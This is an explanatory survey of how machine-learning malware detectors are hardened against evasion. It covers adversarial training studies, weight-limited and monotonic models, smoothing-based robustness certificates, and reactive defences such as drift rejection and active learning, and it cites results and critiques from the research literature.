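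Lucas and colleagues also tried a substitute called Greedy, which takes less computation. It overwrites the most influential bytes with evasive values, regardless of whether the program still runs. Training on these broken files gave some robustness against all three attacks. In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues describe this method as faster but far less effective.

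### What the Rubik study varied

Most of these experiments tested one type of model with one type of feature, so it was unclear which results were general. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) was designed to vary the main factors in adversarial training systematically. Its framework is called Rubik, after the puzzle, because changing one factor affects the others. The results here come from the paper's revised version.

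| Ingredient | Settings tested |
|---|---|
| Data | About 150,000 Android apps from 2016–2018, and about 323,000 from 2012–2018 |
| Features | 10,000 Drebin features, mostly absent from any one app; or the 379 features of RAMDA, a denser representation |
| Model | Linear support vector machine, decision tree, deep neural network |
| Size limit in training | 5 to 100 changed features |
| Share of malware altered in training | 10% to 100% |
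| Attack used in training | PGD, JSMA, PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid |

PGD (projected gradient descent) and JSMA alter feature vectors without checking that a working app could have the resulting features. PGD repeatedly follows the gradient and usually produces examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence. JSMA examples are less extreme. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid are realistic attacks, which make only changes that keep the app working. PK-Greedy, from Pierazzi and colleagues, uses perfect knowledge of the model to choose harmless code to transplant into the malware. EvadeDroid has no knowledge of the model and relies on its verdicts.

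Bostani and colleagues tested every hardened model against both realistic attacks, using 1,000 malicious apps that the model had originally detected. Testing every combination of factors would have required nearly 27,000 models, so they varied a few factors at a time and trained more than 1,000 models in over six months. They gave the attacker the same size limit that the defender had used in training, so their results show what happens when the method of attack is unexpected, but not when the attacker makes more changes than the defender allowed for.

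### Model and features

The effect of adversarial training on the F1 score depended heavily on the type of model. With PGD examples of up to 100 changes, the linear model's score on Drebin features fell from 86.1% to 72.6%. With a limit of 50 changes, the neural network's score rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.7%. If a linear model learns to give a feature less weight in altered malware, it has to do the same in harmless apps, as in the example with A and B. A neural network can weigh a feature differently depending on which other features are present. Bostani and colleagues advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the simulated changes are small or the model classifies the examples with low confidence.

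Altering a larger share of the training malware generally made the models more robust. This reduced the neural network's ordinary accuracy only slightly, but reduced the linear model's a lot. Allowing much larger changes, up to 800 features, helped little or not at all and sometimes did harm.

More confident adversarial examples did not reliably produce more robust models. Bostani and colleagues found that training with JSMA gave a more robust model than training with PGD in 120 of 240 comparisons. For neural networks in particular, weaker examples often gave better results, even though the inner step of adversarial training is meant to find the maximum loss. By contrast, PAD, another adversarial training defence, is based on the assumption that highly confident examples are needed.

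Training on simulated attacks worked better with dense features. Of 20 neural networks trained with JSMA on one of the datasets, 12 achieved more than 50% relative robustness against PK-Greedy with Drebin features, and 17 did so with RAMDA features. Relative robustness is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved. A plausible reason for the difference is that a search can cover more of a space with 379 features (RAMDA) than of one with 10,000 (Drebin). Bostani and colleagues recommend dense representations on these grounds, but before any hardening, both models had lower F1 scores with RAMDA features than with Drebin features: 82.8% compared with 88.9% for the neural network, and 71.3% compared with 86.1% for the linear model.

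### Does the training attack have to be realistic?

Training on changes that real attackers can make seems natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that models hardened with unrealisable examples were less robust against realistic attacks. The Rubik results support this only under some conditions.

With Drebin features, a neural network trained on PK-Greedy examples gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training the same network on unrealistic JSMA examples gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The JSMA examples covered a wider range of attacks than the realistic PK-Greedy examples, which taught the network the patterns of only one.

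With RAMDA features, however, a network trained on EvadeDroid examples was strongly robust against both attacks. EvadeDroid searches without using a gradient, and Bostani and colleagues suggest that in a small feature space this finds weaknesses that a gradient-based search would miss.

They looked for an explanation by comparing the features that mattered in training with those the attack changed. Where protection carried over to a different attack, the two sets overlapped heavily. Smoothness of the decision boundary, another proposed explanation, did not predict robustness as consistently. The overlap agrees with Xu and colleagues' account of their failures ten years earlier, although an overlap observed after the attack is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

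Realistic examples had the clear advantage of preserving ordinary performance. The linear model on Drebin features kept an F1 score of 85.1% after PK-Greedy training, compared with 72.6% after PGD. Unrealistic examples can force a model to treat combinations of features as malicious even though no real malware could have them and harmless apps may already have them.

The drawback of training on realistic attacks is the computing time. PGD and JSMA need at most 0.09 seconds per example, while realistic attacks take over 200 seconds if they build an actual app. Bostani and colleagues reduced this to about one second by calculating in advance how each code change affects the features. Even so, one epoch of training a neural network with PK-Greedy took around 15 hours.

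### Four misconceptions about testing

Bostani and colleagues name four assumptions that can make such results misleading.

*Robust accuracy is enough.* Robust accuracy is the share of altered malware that a hardened model still detects, and it ignores how well the model did before hardening. Bostani and colleagues propose relative robustness instead:

relative robustness = (hardened − original) ÷ (100 − original) × 100

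Relative gain is the share of the gap to full detection that training closes. If training raises detection of altered malware from 40% to 70%, the relative gain is 50%, the same as for an improvement from 80% to 90%. This fairly measures what the training contributed, but a vendor choosing a detector would still prefer the one that catches 90%.

An attacker with perfect knowledge is not always the worst case. Many neural networks trained with PGD were less robust against EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of the model, than against PK-Greedy, which uses perfect knowledge. The two attacks can make different changes, and knowledge can't make up for lacking the right ones. A test with a single white-box attack may therefore overstate a detector's robustness.

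Repeating an experiment makes its result more reliable, but Bostani and colleagues point out that repetition is impractical in large studies and does not remove all randomness. Their recommendation to fix the random seeds, so that others can reproduce each run, is less convincing because a reproducible result can still be a fluke. One of their decision trees had 58.1% robust accuracy with a training limit of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether 55 is a bad setting or that run was unlucky.

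An attack can preserve a program's function and still be unrealistic, because it may leave traces that a defender can remove before classification, such as unused entries in an Android manifest. Robustness against such an attack may mean little, since simple cleaning would have stopped it anyway.

### Does the protection carry over to unseen attacks?

A new attack can differ from the simulated one by making larger changes, searching for changes differently, or using kinds of changes that the simulation left out. The evidence is most encouraging for larger changes. Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on displacement attacks that enlarged files by 1%, and it resisted attacks that enlarged them by 3% and 5% about as well as detectors trained on attacks of those sizes.

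The best evidence on different search methods comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two attacks on Android detectors that transplant pieces of harmless code into malware. REPLICANT learns by trial and error which pieces to use, while APG, an earlier attack, ranks them by their effect on the detector and takes the best ones first. Both attacks had the same pieces available and full knowledge of the target. The researchers hardened seven types of detector for 15 rounds with each attack, then tested the hardened detectors against both.

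| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT protected the detectors against an attack they had not been trained on, but training on APG did not. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of REPLICANT's examples. APG always makes the same choice in the same situation, so its examples keep using a small set of pieces. REPLICANT chooses partly at random while it learns, and its examples cover many more ways to evade the detector. One detector, HCC, was a clear exception, as APG still evaded it 51.2% of the time after REPLICANT training. REPLICANT training also weakened detection more at first. In the first month of testing, it lowered the average F1 score from 80.4% to 74.8%, while APG training lowered it to 77.3%.

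Defenders can also make training more diverse by combining attacks. Lucas and colleagues trained one detector on three attacks together, and it was nearly as robust against each as the best specialised detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, which draws on several attack generators, also reports less evasion than the baseline on both its datasets when the training data included correctly labelled adversarial samples. Combining attacks lets defenders prepare for more of them, but these results don't show how the detectors would handle an attack they weren't trained on.

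Protection often disappears when a new attack makes different changes from those used in training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests detectors that adapt to concept drift against PGD and against MalGuise, an attack that uses a tree search to choose its changes. Training with MalGuise gave no robustness against PGD, and training with PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise, even with a higher size limit for PGD. The paper concludes that robustness belongs to a "model-threat pairing", not to a model alone. Lucas and colleagues, however, found that training reduced the success of an unfamiliar attack by up to 65%. They suggest that displacement training helps against in-place replacement because the two manipulate code in similar ways.

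McFadden and colleagues most directly tested what happens when the attacker has more to work with than the defender guessed. They trained detectors using only half of the available pieces of code, then gave the attacker the other half in steps. REPLICANT evaded detectors hardened with its own attacks 8.7% of the time when both sides had the same pieces, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full set. Against detectors trained with APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

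The attacker in this test transplanted harmless code, the technique the defender had prepared for, but used new pieces of code. Real attackers can collect such pieces from any harmless app, although few would have the full knowledge of the detector that McFadden and colleagues gave their attacker. A defender could keep retraining as new pieces appear, but would then be relying on observed attacks as well as simulated ones.

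## Can a detector be built so that some evasions cannot work?

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against changes like those in its training examples, so attackers can often evade it with different ones. Another proactive defence restricts the model itself. The defender identifies which changes attackers can make easily, then chooses a model whose score those changes can lower only slightly, or not at all. The protection comes from the model's structure, so it holds whichever search method the attacker uses. The strongest form is certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision on a given file.

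### Limiting the weight of each feature

To stop Drebin from relying on a few heavily weighted features, Demontis and colleagues proposed Sec-SVM, which trains the same linear support vector machine but limits every weight:

minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a harmless one. The first term discourages large weights, and the second penalises apps that fall on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it. C sets the balance between them. An ordinary support vector machine has both terms. Sec-SVM adds only the limits lₖ and uₖ, which force training to use more features when it would otherwise rely on one.

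Suppose two detectors use the same ten features, all common in harmless apps, with weights that add up to −5. The first gives two features a weight of −2 and the other eight −0.125, while the second gives all ten −0.5. A harmless app with all ten features gets the same −5 from both. A malicious app with none of them scores 3, and any score of zero or above counts as malware. To evade the first detector, the attacker only needs to add the two heavily weighted features, which lowers the score to −1. Evading the second takes seven features, because six lower the score only to zero.

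If no weight is below −u, K additions can lower the score by at most K × u. An app whose score exceeds the threshold by m therefore stays detected after any set of at most m/u additions. Demontis and colleagues derive a similar bound for additions and removals together, using the largest absolute weight.

In tests by Demontis and colleagues, the worst single change lowered Sec-SVM's score by 0.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the standard detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge had to change 15 features to reduce Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, compared with two for the standard detector. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give a factor of 7.5. They say Sec-SVM is only slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

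Sec-SVM fared less well in a newer comparison. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested it on Android apps from 2022 to 2024, and its F1 score was 26.9%, compared with 30.5% for Drebin. The white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, allowed to transplant up to 100 pieces of harmless code, evaded both detectors every time. Sec-SVM makes evasion harder, but an attacker with thousands of pieces to choose from can still manage it, and a single piece may add several features at once.

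Demontis and colleagues also identify a limit that no choice of weights can overcome. After enough changes, their altered malware had feature vectors almost identical to those of harmless apps, and no learning algorithm can separate two classes that look the same. They tried using only manifest features, which attackers cannot easily remove, but this made the detector significantly worse at detecting ordinary malware.

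### Why added content cannot lower a monotonic score

A defender can go further and forbid negative weights altogether. No feature then counts as evidence that a program is harmless, so adding features can't help the attacker. Non-linear models can have the same property, which is called monotonicity. A detector f is monotonic if raising any of its features never lowers its score. The proof that additions cannot evade it takes two lines:

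1. Let x be a detected program, so f(x) ≥ τ, and let x′ be the same program with content added, so that x′ₖ ≥ xₖ for every feature k.
2. Since f is monotonic, f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, and the detector still flags the program.

The argument holds however much the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows everything about the model, but only if the attacker's edits never lower a feature's value. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, therefore began by examining the features of an existing detector for Windows programs. They asked whether an attacker could easily switch each feature on, off, both or neither, and discarded those that could be switched both on and off.

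Incer and colleagues kept eight of 13 feature categories, at least in part. They kept imported functions because an attacker can easily add an unused import but can't easily remove one that the malware needs. Digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can strip a signature but malware authors struggle to obtain a trusted one. The defender can therefore use the feature "unsigned", which an attacker can easily add but not easily remove. They dropped network addresses and header metadata, among others, because attackers can change them freely. They also merged two features for each imported function, one for imports listed in the file and one for those loaded while the program runs, because an attacker could swap one for the other.

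The proof does not cover malware that the detector missed in the first place, or evasion by removing malicious features. Microsoft notes, in a description of monotonic models, that an attacker would have to remove such features to evade one. Incer and colleagues judge these removals to be "not trivial", but their judgement of how hard removal is does not form part of the proof. Demontis and colleagues describe how an attacker might do it on Android, for example by encrypting a network address and decrypting it when the app runs, so that static analysis no longer finds the string. Hiding function calls this way is riskier, because one mistake can stop the app from working. Herzog and colleagues point out that monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning, since an attacker could add malicious features to harmless programs that later enter the training data.

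If a histogram feature records the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value, appending bytes with other values lowers that share. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms are typically not monotonic for this reason, so a monotonic model built on them would lose its guarantee against appended content.

The same paper proves a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably processed features. For example, if no permitted change can turn a detector's verdict from malicious to benign, the verdict itself is a feature that the attacker cannot lower. So defenders lose nothing in principle by considering only monotonic detectors, but they still have to work out which features to use.

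### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

Making the earlier two-feature detector monotonic means raising the weight of B, the component common in harmless apps, from −1.5 to at least zero. A malicious app can then no longer evade detection by adding B, but B also stops counting in favour of a harmless app that has the suspicious permission A, so that app sets off a false alarm. To avoid such alarms, the vendor has to raise the threshold and miss more malware.

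Incer and colleagues trained and tested their detector on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate on programs newer than its training data. They report a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, which would put that classifier's detection rate at roughly 71% if the drop is relative, or 75% if it is in percentage points. The drop combines the effects of discarding features and constraining the model.

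Herzog and colleagues measured more directly how much the constraint reduces detection performance by training several types of Android detector with and without it. The table gives average F1 scores over 30 months with monthly updates and no attack.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
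| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

None of five attacks evaded any of the monotonic versions, but the constraint has to apply throughout the model. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of the neural network, the white-box attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

MalSets, their own design, loses less because it constrains only one part of the model. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into 200 scores. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest score among the app's features. A linear layer with no negative weights adds up these maxima. An extra feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the network before this step can be of any form. MalSets can also handle feature names that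 didn't exist when it was trained, whereas the other detectors use only a fixed list of 10,000 features.

The longer list of features matters because a monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that contains all the same features. Herzog and colleagues estimate that 32% of malware shares all its features with some harmless app when the detector uses the fixed list, but only 3% does when it reads every feature. MalSets' F1 score is still a fifth lower than that of its unconstrained version.

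The loss of accuracy can be smaller on easier data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotonic detectors on a small collection of PDF files. But it says only that their false-positive rate is under 2%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network.

### Voting on copies with bytes deleted

Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who rewrites or deletes part of a program. Randomised smoothing does, provided the changes are small. The detector makes many randomly damaged copies of a file, classifies each one and takes a vote. A small edit can affect the classification only of copies that retain some trace of it.

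Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, damage the copies by deleting bytes:

1. Delete each byte of the file independently with probability p.
2. Classify what remains with a base model, such as MalConv.
3. Repeat many times, and let μ be the share of copies that the model calls malicious.
4. Flag the file if μ is at least a threshold ν, for example one half.

They train the base model on damaged copies too, since a model trained on whole files generally does badly on fragments.

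To derive the certificate, suppose the attacker inserts r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is distributed exactly like a damaged copy of the original. In those cases the model still votes for malware at the rate μ. Even if every other copy now gets a harmless verdict, the share of malware votes is at least pʳμ. The file therefore stays detected as long as pʳμ ≥ ν, which gives

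r ≤ log(ν/μ) ÷ log p

If the attacker instead overwrites r bytes, the original and altered files produce identical copies whenever the deletion removes all r of those positions. The share of malware votes can then fall by at most 1 − pʳ, so the file is still detected if μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν. Huang and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

For example, if p is 0.995, μ is 0.95 and ν is 0.5, the certificate covers up to 128 inserted bytes, or 119 edits of any kind. In practice the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, so Huang and colleagues use a lower bound on μ. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability instead of certainty, and the detector abstains if the bound is too low.

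With the threshold at one half, a certificate for 128 edits of any kind requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes, so the model has to classify a one-megabyte program from about 5,000 scattered bytes. Even so, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes for MalConv, meaning it classified 91% of test files correctly with a certificate of at least 128 bytes. They call the effect on ordinary accuracy minor. Each certificate takes on the order of a thousand runs of the model, though on much shorter inputs.

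A vendor can extend the protection by lowering the threshold for malware. In the example, reducing ν from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit on insertions from 128 bytes to 310. Fewer copies then have to look malicious before the detector flags a file, so it is also more likely to flag harmless programs.

### Voting on chunks

A detector can also vote without randomness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides a file into non-overlapping chunks of equal size, classifies each one and counts the verdicts. There are few enough chunks to classify them all, so the result is exact.

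Suppose a detector classifies a file by majority vote across 20 chunks of 50,000 bytes each, and 17 of the chunks look malicious. An attacker who overwrites part of the file can change only the votes of the chunks that part touches. If it touches six, at least 11 malicious votes remain against at most nine harmless ones, and the verdict stands. A continuous stretch of 250,000 bytes can touch at most six chunks, so the certificate covers any patch of that length. Changing a single byte in each of seven chunks could produce a tie, so the chunk certificate does not cover those seven edits, though a certificate for 119 edits would.

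The certificate also covers padding at the end of a file and content injected elsewhere. In the example, adding 13 harmless-looking chunks at the end would leave the vote at 17 to 16, and a 14th would tie it. Injection is harder to certify because it can shift every later byte within its chunk or into the next one. Only a few chunks are affected if the later ones keep their contents, as they do when the injected length is a multiple of the chunk size.

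Voting on chunks is also harder for the model, because it has to judge each chunk without seeing the rest, and much of a malicious program may be ordinary code. A detector could instead flag a file if any chunk looked malicious. Appending chunks would then never help the attacker, but wrongly classifying a single chunk as malicious would be enough to flag a harmless program.

### A certificate measured in features

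In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier defence, DRSM, applies de-randomised smoothing to MalConv. They instead apply smoothing to features, using 2,381 measurements of each Windows program. They assume the attacker uses PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code while preserving its behaviour.

They divide the features into groups of about 50. To make a damaged copy, they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add random Gaussian noise to a tenth of the features in the rest. The detector classifies 50 copies and takes the majority verdict. A statistical formula, the Wilson score interval, then gives a cautious lower bound q on the probability that a copy receives that verdict. If q is above one half, the certified radius is

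R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The claim is that no change to the feature vector smaller than R, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, can alter the verdict. In their worked example, 90 out of 100 copies look malicious, q is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius of about 0.23.

This formula comes from earlier work on images that added Gaussian noise to every input value. Giri and colleagues leave most features without noise and don't prove that the formula still applies. An example shows that it can fail. Suppose a model flags a file whenever one feature is at least 5, and a malicious file has exactly 5. The feature stays unchanged in 72% of copies, receives noise in 8% and becomes zero in 20%, so about 76% of copies look malicious. With enough copies, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. But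 an attacker who lowers the feature to 4.999, well within that radius, changes the verdict on the 72%, and the file evades detection. The main detector in the paper uses decision trees, which split on thresholds like this one.

The experiments show that the smoothed detector tolerates random damage. On unaltered files its accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the undefended version, so smoothing caused no apparent loss of accuracy. After PyMetaEngine rewrote the malware, the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of it and the smoothed one 99.86%. A gap appeared only after Giri and colleagues also added synthetic noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, the undefended detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. The noise was random and resembled the damage used in training, which makes it a much weaker test than an attacker searching for the worst change.

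In a repeat of the experiment with MalConv, smoothing reduced accuracy on clean files from 98.70% to 98.33%. Corrupting 40% of the bytes reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 65.54%, while the smoothed one kept 94.76%. But the undefended network still flagged all the malware, so none evaded it. Its accuracy fell because it also flagged harmless files.

### Do the limits match what attackers change?

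Huang and colleagues defend the number of edited bytes as a reasonable proxy for an attacker's effort. Many attacks make one small edit after another while preserving the program's function, so a larger total usually means more work. This is plausible for rewriting instructions, where each edit has to leave the program working, but much less plausible for padding, because an attacker can append 100,000 bytes almost as easily as 100. The displacement attacks that Lucas and colleagues used enlarged files by up to 5%, or about 50,000 bytes for a one-megabyte program. That is hundreds of times more than a 128-byte certificate covers, so the detector may still catch such a file, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

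Byte certificates also cover many changes that no attacker would make, because most random edits to a program break it. Withstanding all these changes uses up part of the detector's protection. Huang and colleagues' method can count whole machine instructions instead of bytes, so rewriting a five-byte instruction counts as one change. This brings the count closer to real edits, but long stretches of added code would still exceed the limit.

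Distance in feature space is even harder to relate to a real edit, since one change to a program can alter many features. Giri and colleagues' detector uses a σ of 0.3 and 50 copies, so its radius is at most 0.3 even when the vote is unanimous. They don't mention rescaling the features. If a count, such as the number of strings in a file, isn't rescaled, adding one string moves the vector by 1, which puts it outside the radius.

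They report that most rewritten programs had feature vectors more than 99% similar to the originals', but this is cosine similarity, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. Two vectors of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 99% are about 14 apart, far more than 0.3.

A monotonic detector's guarantee covers any amount of added content, provided the edit removes no features. Transplanting harmless code into an Android app meets this condition if the original code stays in place, but encrypting strings or replacing function calls does not. An attacker who combines heavy padding with a few such edits can therefore fall outside both this guarantee and one that covers only small edits.

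## How do defenders respond after an evasion is seen?

Proofs and simulated attacks both leave gaps, so some altered malware will get past any detector. A reactive defence starts after the detector has misclassified a malicious file as harmless. Somebody has to discover the error, and attackers can keep using the same trick until an update reaches the protected machines.

### From a missed file to an update

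| Step | Usual methods | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the miss | Customer reports, later verdicts from other products, drift alarms | A successful evasion sets off no alarm |
| Obtain the sample | Uploads from devices, sharing between vendors, honeypots | The file may be on only a few machines |
| Label it | Human analysts, helped by automated analysis | Analysts can study only a few files a day |
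| Update the detector | Signatures, retraining, new features | Training takes time, and new features require old files to be processed again |
| Test for new false positives | Scans of a large collection of clean files | Confirming a very low rate takes a very large test |
| Distribute the update | A new model on a server, or a download to each device | Devices may be offline or slow to install it |

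Sharing samples helps with the first two steps because a file that evades one vendor's model may not evade another's. Honeypots can collect malware that spreads widely, but they are unlikely to receive a program sent to one chosen victim.

Labelling is a bottleneck because analysts can examine only a tiny fraction of the samples that arrive, so their choice of files matters a great deal. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that an antivirus vendor may receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

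Once an analyst has confirmed that a file is malicious, the quickest response is to add a signature, which needs no retraining. A narrow signature is unlikely to cause false alarms, but one that matches only a single file fails as soon as the attacker alters that file again. A broader signature may match harmless programs. He et al. describe this as the difficulty of balancing precision and recall. A signature is therefore best used as a stopgap while the vendor prepares a more general update.

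Retraining can teach the detector a pattern that several evasive files share, provided its features record that pattern. If they don't, the vendor needs new features and has to extract them from old files as well as new ones, which can be slow. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden et al., 2024) estimates that extracting Drebin's features from the whole of AndroZoo, an archive of more than 22 million Android apps, would take the study's three servers close to three years. A vendor has more hardware but also more files to process.

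The update then has to pass a test on clean files. To be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in 100,000, a vendor needs to scan roughly 300,000 representative clean files without a false alarm. The update is easiest to distribute if the model runs on the vendor's own servers, because replacing it there protects every customer at once.

### Why tests must respect time order

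Randomly splitting old and new files between training and test sets lets a detector train on attacks it should not have seen yet. Suppose a malware family first appears in June and has 100 variants. About 80 might go into the training set and 20 into the test set, and the detector would recognise the 20 easily. A detector in real use when the family first appeared would have seen none of the variants. This error overstates the performance of reactive defences in particular, because it removes the delay between a new attack and their response.

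*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) calls this temporal bias. It also identifies spatial bias, which arises when the test data contain an unrealistic share of malware. For example, the same detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, has an F1 score of 94% if half the test files are malicious, 90% if a tenth are, and 62% if one in a hundred is.

TESSERACT is a testing framework that avoids both errors. It trains detectors on older programs, tests them on newer ones and keeps the share of malware realistic. It also introduced area under time (AUT), which summarises a score such as F1 over the whole test period, so that one favourable month cannot make a detector look good. Kan and colleagues applied the framework to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed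 the biases.

The realistic share of malware depends on the setting. Kan and colleagues cite estimates for Android that range from 6% to 16.3%, whereas in some studies of software downloads most files are malicious. Tuning also has to use only data from before the test period. Chen and colleagues train on one year of apps, choose their settings on the next six months and test only on later apps.

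Collections that cover more years now make chronological tests easier. *CITADEL* (2025) uses LAMDA, which contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. But even a chronological test usually leaves out part of the delay in defenders' response, because researchers take their labels from antivirus verdicts that became available later. They can give a file its correct label in the month it appeared, when a real analyst might still have been unsure.

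### Withholding a verdict on unfamiliar files

Rejecting drifting files lets a vendor quarantine likely misclassifications, or send them to an analyst, before anyone reports them. Jordaney and colleagues introduced one such system, Transcend, in 2017, and Barbero and colleagues developed its successor, Transcendent.

Transcendent first needs a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a file looks less like earlier examples of a class. For a linear support vector machine, the score can be the negative of the distance from the decision boundary, so files close to the boundary are the least typical. The system then works as follows:

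1. The detector labels a new file as malicious or benign.
2. The system computes the file's nonconformity score for that class.
3. It compares the score with those of earlier files known to belong to the class. The share with an equal or higher score is the file's p-value, which Barbero and colleagues call its credibility.
4. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the verdict.

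For example, suppose the detector calls an app benign, but only 40 of 1,000 known benign apps are at least as close to the boundary. The p-value is 0.04, so a system with a threshold of 0.10 would withhold the verdict.

The defender chooses the thresholds on data set aside for this purpose. Barbero and colleagues looked for the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of files. The original Transcend had to train the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent's fastest version took 11.5 hours.

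Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. Its AUT for F1 was 0.48 without rejection and 0.95 on the apps accepted by the most accurate version of Transcendent, which splits the data ten ways and takes a vote. Another version kept the monthly F1 score above 0.8 for two years. The test was harder than the one for the original Transcend, which created drift artificially by joining two collections that differed much more than apps normally do from one year to the next.

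In two of the three versions, Drebin's F1 score on the rejected apps was zero, which supports Barbero and colleagues' claim that it would have missed all the rejected malware. It does not support their broader conclusion that Drebin would have misclassified every rejected app, because F1 does not count benign apps that are correctly classified. If Drebin had called every rejected app benign, its score would be zero even if most of them were benign.

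Rejecting files creates extra work. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, well below the estimated capacity of 80, but the whole collection contains only about 142 apps per day. A vendor that received a million files a day and rejected 15% would have to handle 150,000, so it would need another automated stage or much stricter limits. The rejection rate would still be a useful warning, since a steady rise shows that the model is going out of date.

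### Choosing what analysts label

Rejection protects users from doubtful verdicts, while active learning selects files whose labels should improve the next model. *DRMD* (2025) notes that the two are similar enough for one method to do both. The simplest form of active learning selects the files whose predictions are least certain. Analysts label these files, and the defender adds them to the training data and updates the model.

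Chen and colleagues built a version for Android that also accounts for similarity between apps. A neural network called an encoder maps each app to a point in space. Training pulls malware of the same family close together, keeps different malware families fairly close, and pushes malicious and benign apps at least a set distance apart. A second network then classifies each app as malicious or benign based on its position.

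To measure uncertainty, the system takes the predicted label as if it were correct and asks how badly the app's neighbours fit it. Chen and colleagues call the result the pseudo loss:

pseudo loss = average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label + average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label + λ × the classifier's own uncertainty

Here d is the distance to a neighbour in the training data, m is a fixed margin, and λ is the weight of the last term. Suppose m is 0.5 and the detector classifies a new app as benign. The app has two benign neighbours at distances of 0.6 and 0.8, and two malicious ones at 0.4 and 0.6. The first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.5, so the pseudo loss is at least 0.7. If all the app's neighbours were benign and no more than 0.5 away, both terms would be zero. Each month, an analyst labels the apps with the highest pseudo loss as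 benign or malicious and identifies the malware family.

The table gives the average share of malware missed in the months after each update. The baseline is a linear support vector machine that selects the apps with the least certain classifications. The false-positive rate was below 1% in every case.

| Labels per month | Linear model, 2013–2018 | Chen and colleagues, 2013–2018 | Linear model, 2020–2021 | Chen and colleagues, 2020–2021 |
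|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, a model that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average, so even 50 labels a month made a large difference. The choice of method mattered less. Chen and colleagues say their method cuts labelling effort by a factor of eight, because it reaches an F1 score of 89% with 50 labels and the best earlier method needs 400. But the linear model already scores 87.7% with 50 labels, so the factor of eight corresponds to a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. Their method has a much clearer advantage on the newer apps.

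The ransomware family Mecor shows how the choice of files to label affects a detector's recovery. In June 2014, both detectors missed every Mecor sample, and the family accounted for 47% of the malware they missed. Pseudo loss selected some of those samples for labelling, and that detector's F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The linear model's method selected none, and the model's score stayed low for the rest of the year.

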